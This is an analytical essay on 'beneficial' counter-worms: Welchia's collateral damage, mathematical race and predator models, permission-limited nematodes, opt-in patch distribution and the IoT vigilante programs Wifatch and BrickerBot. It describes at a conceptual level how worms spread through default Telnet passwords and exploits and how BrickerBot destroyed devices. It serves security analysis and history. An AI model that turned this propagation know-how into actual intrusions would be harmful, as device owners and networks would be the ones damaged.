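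Welchia probably caused most of Air Canada's trouble on 19 August, though the evidence is less clear. The airline checked in passengers by hand across the country, and its Toronto call centre was also affected. Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations* blames a virus "designed to inoculate against another infection", which fits Welchia but not Blaster or Sobig.F. But a CBC report, reproduced in NANOG's *CBC on Air Canada virus* (2003), blames "a pair of computer viruses". IT World Canada's *Cisco warns of Nachi threat* says the airline delayed and cancelled some flights. The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* says that flight operations systems were unaffected and that the airline was still recovering from the previous week's power blackout. Some of the queues may have been due more to the blackout than to the virus.

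In September Welchia infected Windows machines on the unclassified network of the State Department in Washington and slowed the department's email. Staff disconnected the network used by the system that checks visa applicants against nearly 15 million records of known or suspected terrorists and other criminals. The system was unavailable from noon until 9 p.m., and consulates issued no visas until they could run the checks. In IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, a spokeswoman said that the shutdown was purely a precaution and denied early reports suggesting that a virus had infected the visa system itself. Welchia therefore caused the interruption only indirectly, and an infection by Blaster would presumably have led to the same precaution.

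Welchia also infected cash machines at two financial institutions in August. Poulsen (2003) describes this as the first confirmed case of malicious code getting into cash machines. The machines, made by Diebold, ran a version of Windows XP and began scanning for others to infect. The banks' security systems noticed the unusual traffic and cut them off automatically. Diebold did not name the banks, and Abreu reports that the number of machines was unknown, so the disruption was not necessarily large. Someone who writes a counter-worm might not expect it to reach cash machines.

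Smaller cases give a better idea of the work involved. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports interference with Kentucky state computers that handled vehicle registration, food stamps and child support. At Bransfield's organisation, the infected laptop overwhelmed a firewall one evening, and he unplugged it at about midnight. The next morning a colleague connected several new servers, and the worm spread again faster than the staff could find the infected machines. They shut down every workstation and file server in the operations centre, cut off a neighbouring office of about 1,000 users, and cleaned the machines with tools burned onto CDs. The centre lost about 4 hours and the office about 10.

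### How much good it did

Nobody appears to have counted the machines that Welchia patched. An estimate would start with all the machines it infected and subtract those that had the wrong language, were behind a proxy, lacked the right service pack or failed to download the patch for some other reason. Some downloads failed because of the worm's own traffic. A critic quoted in IT World Canada's article on Cisco said the scanning made it nearly impossible for a machine to download the patch.

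Even so, the worm may have helped many PCs. An English, Chinese or Korean home PC with a direct broadband connection avoided most of these problems, and its owner often would not have patched it for months. A properly installed patch remained after the worm deleted itself in 2004. These owners ended up with a safer computer after an unexpected restart and a few months of scanning, most of which they probably never noticed.

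Donelan's experience supports the case for finding some way to reach such people. He found that phone calls, emails and press coverage were about as ineffective as doing nothing at getting home users to repair their computers. Companies did better because they had technicians to do the repairs. He also observed that connecting an unpatched computer to the internet to download the patch was risky. These are weaknesses in the usual advice to wait for owners to patch, and Welchia's critics had little answer to them.

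Home users with neglected PCs probably gained most from Welchia, while organisations with large internal networks, including some that were about to install the patch anyway, suffered most from its pings. Welchia's author had no way to ask either group about this trade-off, and the worm did not distinguish between them.

The timing further weakens the case for Welchia, because Blaster's activity had already fallen sharply before Welchia appeared, as people patched machines, disconnected them or blocked the worm's traffic. Welchia also did not eliminate Blaster, and infected machines were still scanning for new machines to infect a year later. Welchia could have helped most by protecting machines against later worms that used the same flaw, but it is hard to say how often it did so without a count of successful patches.

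Welchia's author probably did mean to patch machines, although the critic in IT World Canada's article called the patching a pretence by someone who really wanted to crash networks. An author who wanted only to cause damage would hardly have needed eight patch links, a check for machines that were already patched and an expiry date. The code also contained a message that included "I love my wife & baby" and a notice that the worm would remove itself in 2004. None of this proves good intentions, but well-meant incompetence explains the evidence better than a deliberate attempt to crash networks.

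### Welchia.B against MyDoom

A new variant, Welchia.B, appeared on 12 February 2004 and targeted another worm, MyDoom. The timing was even worse than before, because MyDoom.A was programmed to stop spreading that same day, as Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) notes. Infected files remained on people's computers, however, and still needed cleaning up. eWeek's *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message* says that the variant removed MyDoom.A and MyDoom.B and tried to undo some of their damage. It also downloaded security patches from Microsoft.

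Welchia.B spread through the old flaws and some additional ones. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-supported project that collects reports of attacks, estimated in *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* that about 70,000 additional sources were scanning the ports the worm used. Welchia.B was set to run for about three months, according to InformIT. The center later reported another variant, Welchia.K, which relied only on flaws for which fixes had been available since 2003.

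Welchia.B also defaced some web servers. F-Secure's *Welchi.B* describes a message that read "LET HISTORY TELL FUTURE !" and referred to the atomic bombs of the Second World War. The message had nothing to do with removing MyDoom. It isn't clear whether the original author wrote the variant or somebody else adapted the code. Either way, somebody used a program that patched computers to publish a political opinion on them, which is much the kind of misuse Bontchev objected to.

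### Weaver's verdict

Nicholas Weaver sent his "final nail" message to Bugtraq on 21 August 2003, three days after Welchia appeared and before the variants did. It was little more than a link to a news article about the Navy. Weaver wrote that three-quarters of the Navy's intranet had reportedly been unusable because of the "beneficial" worm.

The figure may be too high. Route Fifty's count of 50,000 PCs is roughly half the network's 96,815 users, although PCs and users are not the same thing, and a network can be unusable even for people whose own machines are clean. Even half would be disastrous for a program meant to help, on a network that Blaster had failed to enter.

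Welchia alone is not enough to rule out every possible counter-worm. CRClean, which waited for infected machines to make contact, would not have sent the pings, and a slower Welchia would have sent fewer. But Welchia was not especially careless compared with its predecessors. It avoided machines it had already infected, looked for an existing patch, chose a patch by language and mostly stopped on time. Its author apparently did not foresee what several hundred copies would do to the routers inside somebody else's network, and had no evident way to slow them down after finding out.

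## Whether a counter-worm can win the race, and designs to keep one in bounds

Welchia appeared a week after Blaster, when Blaster's activity was already falling. A counter-worm released sooner might have done better. The improvement depends on how many machines the first worm has infected by the time the counter-worm is released, and on whether the counter-worm can enter those machines as well as vulnerable machines not yet infected. A simple model quantifies both effects.

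### Racing for unprotected machines

Suppose that N machines have the same flaw. The worm holds I of them, the counter-worm holds P, and S are still unprotected, so S + I + P = N. Both programs scan at random and at the same speed. The contact rate b is the rate at which one copy reaches any particular machine, so a single copy among N unprotected machines would enter about bN of them in an hour. If neither program can enter a machine that the other holds, they gain machines at these rates:

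dI/dt = bIS

dP/dt = bPS

Each copy of either program gains bS machines an hour, so at any moment both programs are growing by the same percentage, and the ratio of I to P never changes. If the worm holds 10,000 of 100,000 machines when the first copy of the counter-worm starts, the ratio stays at 10,000 to 1 until no unprotected machines are left, and the counter-worm ends with about ten machines.

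Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *white worms don't work*, got much the same answer from a simulation of 300,000 vulnerable machines, with each copy sending 200 probes a second. They released the counter-worm when the worm held only 30 machines. If the ratio of counter-worm to worm stayed constant, the counter-worm would end with 1 machine in 31, or 3.2%. Its median share over 100 runs was under 3%. At that scanning speed, a worm grows from one machine to 30 in about four minutes, so somebody would have to notice the worm, write the counter-worm and release it within that time.

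A faster scanner helps less than one might expect. If the counter-worm scans r times as fast as the worm, then in the time the worm grows by some factor, the counter-worm grows by that factor to the power r. A worm that already holds 10,000 of 100,000 machines can grow at most tenfold, so a counter-worm that starts on one machine and scans twice as fast ends with at most about 100. To take as many machines as the worm, it would have to scan nearly seven times as fast. Weaver and Ellis add that a malicious author can copy any technique that speeds up the counter-worm, such as listing vulnerable addresses in advance. A careful author can, but Blaster's scanner was slow, and the counter-worm's author can study the worm first.

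The other remedy is to shorten the delay. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a method that turns a captured worm into a counter-worm against the original, and simulated it with Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, a 2003 worm that infected most of its targets within ten minutes. Reusing the original worm's exploit saves the time needed to write a new one. But releasing a counter-worm automatically also requires detecting attacks automatically. According to Weaver and Ellis, the best worm detectors of the time produced slightly more than one false alarm a day. A false alarm could be a disaster if it released a worm, rather than just a nuisance that blocked some traffic for an hour.

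### Taking over infected machines

The counter-worm's prospects improve a good deal if it can enter the machines that the worm holds. Every machine it does not yet hold is then a target:

dP/dt = bP(S + I) = bP(N − P)

The solution is an S-shaped curve in which the counter-worm eventually takes over every machine. For 100,000 machines and bN equal to 1 per hour, a counter-worm that starts from one copy holds half the machines after about 11.5 hours and 99% after about 16, regardless of the worm's head start.

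The head start still determines how many machines the worm reaches first. If the counter-worm starts from one copy, it reaches (S/I) × ln(1 + I) machines before the worm does, where S and I are the values when the counter-worm is released. The table gives the results for 100,000 machines and equal scanning speeds.

| Machines the worm holds when the counter-worm starts | Machines the counter-worm ends with, without takeover | Machines the worm enters at some point, with takeover |
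|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 31,000 |
| 100 | 990 | 95,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99,900 |

The worm needs less than five hours to reach its first 100 machines. Even after a delay that short, the counter-worm mostly cleans up infections and prevents very few.

How much cleanup helps depends on when the worm does its damage. Shakkottai and Srikant point out in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* that Code Red and Blaster spread first and attacked other sites on a preset date, so removing either one before that date would have prevented most of the harm. Cleanup would have prevented less of the harm from Witty, which damaged data on the disks of the machines it infected.

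In *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy tested takeover in a simulation that followed individual packets among 1,000 machines. With equal scanning speeds and no delay, the worm infected 35% of the machines at some point, close to the 31% that the equations give. With a counter-worm twice as fast, the figure fell to 2%. The simulated worms spread within seconds, so an equally fast counter-worm had to start within half a second to keep infections below half of the machines.

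Those results assume that the counter-worm carries the patch inside itself, always recognises the worm, and never has to restart a machine, all of which favour the counter-worm. They also depend on how the worm scans. A counter-worm with twice the worm's speed and a preference for nearby addresses held infections to 2.2% when the worm scanned purely at random, but to no lower than 80% when the worm sent half its own probes to nearby addresses.

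Real machines also meet each other at unequal rates, although the equations assume equal ones. In their study of phone worms, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy used 62 days of wireless network records from the University of Southern California and found that the most active fifth of users accounted for 72% of all encounters. In simulations based on those records, starting with many immune machines could make up for a late counter-worm, so much of the protection came from ordinary patching before the outbreak.

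A counter-worm may also be unable to take over an infected machine. Weaver and Ellis say that attackers routinely close the hole they came in by so that nobody else can take the machine. Some worms close it by accident. On Windows 2000, for instance, Blaster's exploit never returned control to the program it attacked, so nothing could enter by that route again. The counter-worm then needs a second flaw, or a mistake in the worm. Weaver and Ellis admit that ordinary patching tools have the same trouble, since malware often disables them.

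### The cost of winning

In both versions of the race, every machine that either program enters starts to scan, so the counter-worm's scanning peaks when no machines are left to enter. With 4.3 billion addresses, a bN of 1 per hour means about 12 probes a second from each copy. After 16 hours, about 99,000 copies are sending 1.2 million probes a second to look for the last 1,000 machines. Unless something stops them, they continue at that rate after they have found the last one. Welchia flooded networks partly for this reason.

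Researchers who compared defences took the load on the network into account. In *Comparing passive and active worm defenses*, Liljenstam and Nicol (2004) compare active measures, which patch or clean machines, with passive ones, which block or slow the worm. A related paper, *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, proves that the active designs can be ranked by strength. It also measures the total bandwidth that the worm and the defence use and the highest scanning rate that the network has to endure.

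The passive measures also had a large drawback. Shakkottai and Srikant summarise an earlier numerical comparison in which filtering out the worm's traffic did as well as patching worms only when the filters covered 89% of machines. Covering that many would take a great deal of cooperation between network operators, which a counter-worm doesn't need. This is probably the best technical argument for counter-worms in the literature.

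Another defence, from a commenter on Schneier's blog, is that a counter-worm uses the same hole as the worm and so enters only machines the worm would have infected anyway. This is true in the model, where an unopposed worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine. But real owners also protect their machines themselves, as many did in the week before Welchia, so a late counter-worm enters some machines that would have escaped infection.

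### When a reboot wipes both programs

Some malware lives only in a machine's memory and disappears when the machine restarts, as Hajime and Mirai did on the devices they competed for from 2016. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy's phone model has a term for this, which returns infected machines to the unprotected group. Suppose that machines reboot at a rate g, that the counter-worm has its own contact rate c, and that neither program can enter a machine the other holds:

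dI/dt = bIS − gI

dP/dt = cPS − gP

The worm now grows only while S is above g/b, because below that level reboots remove copies faster than the worm makes them. The counter-worm grows only while S is above g/c. If the counter-worm scans faster than the worm, c is larger than b, so it can keep growing after the worm has begun to shrink. It pushes S down towards g/c, which is too low for the worm, and the worm dies out. If the worm scans faster, it drives out the counter-worm in the same way.

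In the earlier example, a worm holds 10,000 of 100,000 machines and a counter-worm scans twice as fast. Without reboots, the counter-worm ends with about 100 machines. If each machine reboots once a day on average, the counter-worm holds as many machines as the worm after about eight days and then almost completely replaces it. Each reboot reopens a machine to both programs, and the faster scanner usually infects it first.

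Even after the counter-worm wins, about 2,000 machines are unprotected at any moment because they have just restarted. The counter-worm must keep scanning indefinitely, because if it expired, all 100,000 machines would soon be open to the next worm. Each side also gains by scanning harder than the other, which is bad for everyone else on the network. A counter-worm can avoid these problems only by making a change that survives a reboot, such as installing a patch.

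### Predators that multiply only when they catch something

A counter-worm would need less scanning if it made copies only when it found an infection. Toyoizumi and Kara (2002), in *Predators*, worked out the mathematics of such a program. Their predator looks for infected machines, removes the worm from any it finds, and only then sends out a limited number of copies. They used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals and their prey. With x infected machines and y predators,

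dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = kxy

Here r is the worm's growth rate, a is the share of all infected machines that one predator cleans in an hour, and k is the product of a and the average number of copies that a predator makes after each success. The infection shrinks once there are more than r/a predators. If k is too small, the worm spreads widely before that point, and if k is too large, the predators become an outbreak themselves. Toyoizumi and Kara derive the value of k that minimizes the peak total of worms and predators. This value does not depend on how many machines were infected at the start, which would be unknown.

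With r set to 2 per hour and both a and k set to 1/100 for Code Red, the total of worms and predators stays at about 2,000, compared with the 359,000 machines that Code Red infected.

Most of that improvement comes from the choice of a. A Code Red copy finds 2 of 359,000 vulnerable machines an hour, so it reaches any particular one at a rate of about 1 in 180,000 per hour. A predator that scanned the same way would do no better, so setting a to 1/100 means assuming that it finds infected machines about 1,800 times as efficiently. Without that advantage, r/a would be 359,000, and the infection would not begin to shrink until there were as many predators as vulnerable machines.

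Toyoizumi and Kara suggest that a predator could look for the packets a worm sends out. CRClean, an unreleased counter-worm, did this by waiting for infected machines to probe it. But a worm that scans at random hits a predator listening on one address no more often than the predator would find the worm by searching. To reach the assumed rate, each predator would have to listen on about 1,800 addresses.

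A decoy can do that without being a worm. *Disabling Worms With Honeypots* (Provos, 2004) describes virtual honeypots, which are imitation machines that exist only in software. When an infected machine contacts one, the system enters that machine and immunises it. Two hundred decoys with 1,800 addresses each would supply the r/a predators that the Code Red example requires. There would be about 360,000 decoy addresses, or roughly one for each vulnerable machine, so a copy of the worm would be about as likely to hit a decoy as a victim. Toyoizumi and Kara's theorem shows that the best multiplication rate is zero when there are more than r/a predators at the start, so a defence with enough decoys does not need to copy itself.

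Like CRClean, Provos's design changes machines without their owners' consent, but only machines that have attacked it. It cannot clean a machine if the worm has closed the security hole it used to get in, and a worm that mainly scans nearby addresses, as Welchia did, may seldom reach the decoys.

### Nematodes and permission for each network

Dave Aitel proposed "nematodes", beneficial worms that would still exploit machines and copy themselves, but with limits on where they could go. As Weaver and Ellis describe it, a nematode would need permission in one of three forms. The target machine could hold a token that allows entry, a central server could authorise each attack, or the worm could carry a map of the networks it may enter and the routes it may take between them. Aitel called this map a white graph, and it might allow a nematode to attack addresses in a certain range if it is already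 inside that range.

Weaver and Ellis see no point in the token or the server, because anyone who can set up either one could use a patching tool instead, at much lower risk. They worry that the map could be wrong. Many organisations use the same private address ranges, so an infected laptop that moves to another company's network may appear to be somewhere the map allows. Every copy of a nematode carries any error in its map, whereas an error in an ordinary vulnerability scanner's target list affects only the machines on that list.

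Aitel gives up reaching neglected machines on other people's networks. Most of the technical risk remains, because the nematode still enters through an exploit that may crash the machine. Its remaining use is to find computers that an organisation's own administrators have forgotten. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* also suggests that active defences could be used immediately on networks with a single owner.

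Weaver and Ellis would instead refuse a connection to any machine that does not run the required security software. This works on a well-run network. A badly run one may well need a counter-worm, but its administrators are also less likely to map the network accurately.

### Microsoft's "friendly worms"

In February 2008 New Scientist reported that Microsoft researchers wanted software updates to spread like worms. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft research revives 'friendly worm' ideas* (2008) described software that would probe for uninfected machines and move on once it had covered the local network. The research, by Vojnović, Gupta and colleagues, appeared in *Sampling Strategies for Epidemic-Style Information Dissemination* (2008), a mathematical paper on the fewest probes a spreading message needs to reach a given share of its audience.

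If a worm starts from very few machines and scans at random, the total number of probes needed to reach a fraction f of the machines is the number of addresses multiplied by ln(1/(1 − f)). For the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, that means about 3 billion probes to reach half the machines and 20 billion to reach 99%. But machines cluster in some parts of the address space. Vojnović and colleagues prove that the best strategy is always to probe the parts with the most unreached machines per address. They also prove that, for any target fraction, a fixed division of probes worked out in advance can do equally well.

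Suppose that 90% of the machines sit in a tenth of the addresses. By the paper's formulas, the best strategy then reaches half the machines with about 350 million probes, 88% fewer than random scanning would need. Reaching 99% takes about 12 billion, only 38% fewer. Better scanning could therefore have avoided much of the traffic that Welchia caused, but it helps least with the last few machines. The best strategy also requires knowing where the machines are, and the internet measurements that the researchers examined conflicted. They therefore proposed simpler rules by which each copy adjusts its scanning to the results of its own probes.

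None of this requires an exploit. The paper uses "infected" for a machine that has received the message and "susceptible" for one that is interested in receiving it. It also discusses malicious worms, mainly because people who design defences want to know how few probes an efficient worm would need. After the press coverage, Microsoft added a notice that there were "no current plans" to put the work into its products. Vojnović told ZDNet that the research was about distributing data of all types.

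Schneier called the idea "stupid" and reprinted his earlier essay arguing that benevolent worms are a bad way to distribute software. Several of his readers correctly replied that he had misunderstood the paper. WeLiveSecurity's *less worms than leeches* (2008) described the research as "several levels of abstraction away" from the self-distributing patches in the New Scientist story.

His criticism is much stronger against the worms he thought Microsoft was proposing. In a fuller extract from the essay, which Schneier had posted in 2005, he argues from experience that nobody can predict what a worm will do once it is loose. Bugs in supposedly harmless viruses crashed machines and clogged networks, while many worms meant to be destructive turned out to be harmless. Even in an ordinary office, a patch that works on one computer may fail on the next. Administrators who distribute software automatically,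 he says, have all wrecked hundreds of machines at the press of a button, even with systems that, unlike a worm, they could stop.

This part of the argument doesn't depend on consent, so some of it also applies when recipients are willing. If a faulty update spreads from machine to machine, the vendor cannot withdraw it just by taking it off a server.

### Patches that subscribers pass to each other

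Opt-in distribution can let a patch spread from machine to machine without breaking into any of them. Shakkottai and Srikant modelled a provider whose customers have subscribed to its patches. They compared a system where everybody downloads from a fixed set of servers with one where each patched machine also supplies the patch to others.

One analysis assumed a worm like Code Red, with about 360,000 vulnerable machines and 1.8 infections an hour from each copy. Such a worm reaches most of those machines in about seven hours. Fixed servers fall behind because they deliver patches at a constant rate while the worm grows exponentially. Even if each server can deliver 300 patches in the time one copy of the worm takes to infect one machine, about 200,000 machines are infected after seven hours, and clearing them takes about 25 hours. *Using Predators to Combat Worms and Viruses* (2004) also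 criticizes central distribution, saying that removing the bottlenecks would require an impractically large number of servers.

When subscribers share the patch, the number of suppliers also grows exponentially. If the patch spreads γ times as fast as the worm, the peak number of infected machines is on the order of N to the power 1/γ. For a patch twice as fast, that is the square root of 360,000, or 600. Shakkottai and Srikant put the peak at around 1,000 and the time to clear the infection at about five hours. If the patch is no faster than the worm, most machines still become infected. Because the peak depends on the ratio of the two speeds, slowing the worm helps as much as speeding up the patch. Shakkottai and Srikant suggest limiting how quickly a machine can open new connections, which hampers a scanning worm but few ordinary programs.

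Shakkottai and Srikant note that the same equations would describe a patching worm. But subscribers have a practical advantage because they don't need to search for each other. Weaver and Ellis point out that a patching system can open its connections in advance and send the same data to many machines at once, so in principle it can distribute a patch faster than any worm can spread.

The model also assumes that infected machines can still fetch the patch. Milan Vojnović and Ayalvadi Ganesh assumed the opposite in their 2005 study of automatic patching. As Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy describe it, a worm in that study blocks the patch on any machine it reaches first. As in the race without takeover, a late start is then very hard to make up.

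The price of this design is coverage. Like Bontchev's signed invitations, it leaves out the owners who never sign up.

### Alerts that the receiver can check

A patch takes time to write, and a program that accepts patches from strangers is a tempting target for attackers. A warning is smaller than a patch, and the receiving machine's own settings can determine how it responds. In a comment on Schneier's 2005 post, Nicholas Weaver estimated that he could send a description of a new worm to participating machines in under ten seconds through Akamai, a company with servers around the world.

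Schneier's post described simulations in which decoy machines analyse a worm and send out a countermeasure. In a network of 50,000 computers, 0.4% of them decoys, the worm infected 5% before the defence stopped it. In a network of 200 million with the same proportion of decoys, it infected 0.001%. The worm infects a smaller share of a larger network because one decoy is enough to detect it, and it will probably hit one after about the same number of infections whatever the network's size. Eran Shir, one of the researchers, explained in the comments that they meant to distribute a small file for recognising the worm, not a worm or a patch.

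False alerts are the weak point, because an attacker could use them to make thousands of machines block legitimate traffic. In *Phagocytes* (Chen, Lua and colleagues, 2011), some members of a file-sharing network act as guards that watch the other members' connections, cut off those that behave like infected machines, and hand out patches digitally signed by the provider. To limit false alerts, a guard passes on an alert it has received only after more than a set number of neighbouring guards have sent it. A high threshold makes false alerts harder to spread but also slows down genuine ones. Members must let the guards monitor their traffic, and the design assumes that a worm cannot switch the monitoring off.

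Vigilante, a system that Manuel Costa and colleagues published in 2005, removes the need to trust the sender at all. It uses what they called self-certifying alerts:

1. Some machines run their software with extra checks, which notice when data from the network is about to take control of a program.
2. A machine that detects an attack sends out an alert. The alert contains the messages that carried out the attack and states what kind of control they give.
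3. Each receiving machine replays those messages against an isolated copy of the vulnerable program. If the attack succeeds there, the alert is genuine.
4. The receiving machine then generates its own filter to block such messages.

A dishonest sender can waste some of the receiver's time but cannot make it accept a report of a flaw that does not exist. Because the method also works before any patch is available, Chen and colleagues suggest adding Vigilante to their own system.

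The tradeoff is that Vigilante does not repair machines. The filter keeps the worm out of a healthy machine but does nothing for an infected one, and the flaw remains until somebody installs a patch. Each alert also contains a working attack, although by then the worm is already sending the same attack to any machine it can reach. The owner must install Vigilante before the worm arrives, and few owners of neglected routers or cameras would do that, even if the devices could run it.

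## Linux.Wifatch and BrickerBot: repairing or disabling neglected devices

Opt-in schemes leave out owners who never sign up, and by the 2010s many of those owners had a router, camera or video recorder with a poorly protected computer inside. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) describes millions of such devices with default passwords, easily exploited flaws and poor arrangements for software updates. Many accepted logins from the internet through Telnet, an old protocol that gives the user a command line on the machine, so an attacker who knew the factory password did not need an exploit.

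Some owners could not have fixed this even if they had known about it. According to Infosec Institute's *Vigilante Malware*, experts at Carnegie Mellon University warned in August 2015 that home routers from several vendors had passwords built into their software. The experts suggested blocking Telnet with a firewall rule, which helps only owners who know how to set one up.

An infected camera usually keeps showing pictures, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything. *Understanding the role of IoT end users in Miria-Like bot remediation* notes that home users often fail to detect or remove infections. Much of the harm falls on strangers. In December 2014, a group called Lizard Squad knocked Sony's and Microsoft's gaming networks offline with a tool that drew on thousands of hacked home routers. Owners were sometimes harmed too. In Poland, criminals changed the settings on home routers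 to intercept bank logins and steal money.

### How Wifatch worked

In November 2014 a researcher exploring his home router found processes that did not belong there. They appeared under an ordinary system folder but were running from somewhere else. They belonged to Linux.Wifatch, which, like Cheese and Welchia, hid from the owners its authors meant to help. Symantec (2015) published an analysis of it the following October.

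Wifatch looked for devices that accepted Telnet connections and tried weak or default passwords. Its developers said their favourite was "password". Logging in this way is much less likely to crash a device than an exploit like Blaster's, which overwrites memory. However, Symantec found one module that seemed to contain an exploit for video recorders made by the surveillance company Dahua.

The authors wrote most of Wifatch in Perl, a programming language that small devices often cannot run, so they included an interpreter for each type of processor. Wifatch checked the device for known families of malware and tried to remove them. It could miss a new family until the authors updated it, but its copies formed a peer-to-peer network that distributed updates, and Welchia's author had no comparable way to correct a mistake.

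To keep other malware out, Wifatch stopped the device's Telnet service and left a message in its place. *Benevolent malware?* (Wanner, 2016) reproduces a version that asks owners to disable Telnet, change their passwords or update the firmware. Owners would see the message only if they tried to connect by Telnet, which most would never do. Wanner found the message while looking for a machine infected with Mirai, a worm that built large IoT botnets in 2016.

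Wifatch could set Dahua recorders to restart every week. Symantec guessed that Wifatch's developers had no proper way to defend these recorders and settled for clearing out malware at intervals. This protection is weak because the recorder can be infected again the same way after each restart. If other malware takes a day on average to reinfect the recorder, weekly restarts keep it clean about a seventh of the time, or less than 1% of the time if reinfection takes an hour.

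Restarting a device also removed Wifatch itself. Its developers admitted this in their message and warned that an unsecured device would soon catch Wifatch again, or something worse. Owners could therefore delete a copy at any time, but they had to secure the device to keep Wifatch out for good. Symantec mentions no expiry date, and Wanner found a copy still running two years after the first report.

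### How many devices it reached

After monitoring the peer-to-peer network for several months, Symantec estimated that it contained tens of thousands of devices. SecurityWeek (2015) reports that about a third were in China, 16% in Brazil, 9% each in Mexico and India, and 5% in the United States. Most of the devices were routers and cameras.

Later figures are higher. Softpedia's *Lizard Squad Is Battling Some Unknown White Hats for Control* gives the authors' own count as 50,000 to 70,000 devices in early 2016, while a member of Lizard Squad boasted of 150,000 to 200,000. The Christian Science Monitor's *Your Internet router is a security risk. Here's why* says that Wifatch's authors had entered more than 100,000 home routers over the previous year. The figures are compatible. Restarting a device removed Wifatch, so it would have entered more devices over a year than it held at any one time.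 None of the figures shows how many infections Wifatch prevented, which would have required comparing its devices with similar ones it had not reached.

### What the White Team published and what it kept back

Within days of Symantec's analysis, a group calling itself the White Team came forward as Wifatch's developers and published source code under a free licence. Symantec researcher Mario Ballano confirmed that the code was genuine, according to SecurityWeek's *Developers of Mysterious Wifatch Malware Come Forward*. The group withheld the code that infected devices, parts of the control system and the private key for signing commands, so that others could not easily repurpose the program. Markus Kern had similarly broken CRClean's code before publishing it.

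The White Team said it had written Wifatch to learn, to understand, for fun, and for everyone's security, in that order. It agreed with the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman that ethical software needs a free licence and should ask before acting. Wifatch had the licence but did not ask, so the group described itself as "only half way there".

Wifatch contained general-purpose back doors that let its operators do almost anything on a device. Each copy checked a command's digital signature before running it, so an outsider who joined the peer-to-peer network could not forge a command without the operators' key. The operators sent their commands through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

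The evidence of restraint is fairly good. Symantec saw no malicious action in months of monitoring Wifatch and found no code for attacking other sites. Its developers also made the program easy to study by leaving in their debugging messages and not scrambling the code. But hardly any owner could have checked the code, and even an expert could vouch only for the version they had examined, since a signed update could change it the next day. The White Team openly acknowledged the problem, saying that owners could trust its intentions but that this was "of no help", because somebody might steal the key or find a bug that let anyone in.

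The group also felt bad about using other people's devices. It argued that the bandwidth, electricity and money saved by removing malware should outweigh this use, but it gave no figures. The argument is plausible for a camera already scanning for victims or mining cryptocurrency, but weaker for a clean device, where the benefit depends on the chance of a later infection.

Ted Harrington, a security consultant, compared Wifatch to somebody who breaks into a house to leave a note about the poor alarm. The comparison is unfair to Wifatch because it omits that the worm also removes other malware and closes the way in, but it is generous in omitting the backdoor that Wifatch keeps.

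### A repair that survives a restart

De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues (2017), in *AntibIoTic*, argued that the main weakness of Wifatch and similar programs was that a restart undid their work. They proposed a worm that would make lasting repairs:

1. It enters a device with a known password, removes other malware and notifies the owner.
2. If the owner does nothing, it tries to change the device's startup settings so that it survives a restart.
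3. It then changes the administrator's password or installs newer firmware.
4. Once the device is secure, it stops running.

Each copy would also send regular signals to a central server. If the signals stopped, the server would try to enter the device again as soon as it came back online.

This would fix Wifatch's main weakness but remove a useful safeguard, which was that an owner could get rid of Wifatch by unplugging the device. A new password might lock the owner out, and the wrong firmware can leave a device unable to start. De Donno and colleagues acknowledge that breaking in without consent is illegal in several countries and that they are asking owners to trust them blindly. They hope that open source code and a large community will earn that trust, but an owner who has never heard of the project can hardly trust it.

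### BrickerBot's attacks

BrickerBot made lasting changes too, but it destroyed devices instead of repairing them. To "brick" a device is to damage its software so badly that the device no longer works. The security company Radware first recorded the attacks on 20 March 2017. Radware's *“BrickerBot” Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017) describes how BrickerBot logged in through Telnet by guessing passwords, overwrote the device's storage, cut its internet connection and deleted its files. Radware's *BrickerBot – The Dark Knight of IoT* recounts how a colleague of one Radware researcher tested the commands on his own camera. The camera stopped responding, and pressing the factory reset button did not restore it.

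In the first four days, Radware's honeypot logged 1,895 attempts from one group of machines and 333 from a second source that used Tor. In April, a new version made 1,118 attempts in 12 hours from at most 15 machines, according to Radware's *BrickerBot: Back With A Vengeance* (2017). These figures do not show how many devices BrickerBot destroyed, because the honeypots did not carry out its commands and so it could attack them repeatedly. A real camera would have dropped offline after the first successful attack.

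BrickerBot attacked from a separate pool of machines, and nobody has shown that it was a self-copying worm. Radware found that it installed no program on its victims and, unlike Mirai, did not grow exponentially. The first wave came mostly from Ubiquiti network equipment. The author, who called himself Janit0r, later wrote in *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017) that he had taken over hundreds of thousands of routers belonging to internet providers, using a partly automated program that he considered too dangerous to publish. That program may have spread like a worm, but it is impossible to tell without the code.

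The devices BrickerBot attacked did not go on to attack others, so it is evidence about acting without owners' consent rather than about self-propagation. Its author also kept control that a worm's author may lose. When he announced his retirement in December 2017, he could end the campaign by stopping his own machines.

### The claim of ten million devices

Janit0r claimed to have disabled about 200,000 devices by January 2017 and more than two million by late April, according to Silicon UK. In his farewell text, he put the total at over 10 million in 13 months. Radware said it could not assess how widespread the attacks were. ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), a US government alert, also had no information on the number of attacking machines.

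If Janit0r's figure of 10 million is right, he disabled enough devices for nearly 70 botnets the size of the one that flooded the hosting company OVH in 2016. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) reports that Mirai used 145,000 devices in that attack. F5's *BrickerBot*, by a researcher at another security company, calls 10 million "barely a blip" beside the 8.4 billion IoT devices forecast for 2017. That comparison is less useful because most of the 8.4 billion were presumably not open to the kind of attack BrickerBot used.

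As indirect evidence, he cited figures from the network company Akamai, which counted 89% fewer traffic floods of over 100 gigabits a second in the first quarter of 2017 than a year earlier, and none in the second quarter. F5 had also noticed a lull in attacks on IoT devices and speculated that vigilante programs might be the reason.

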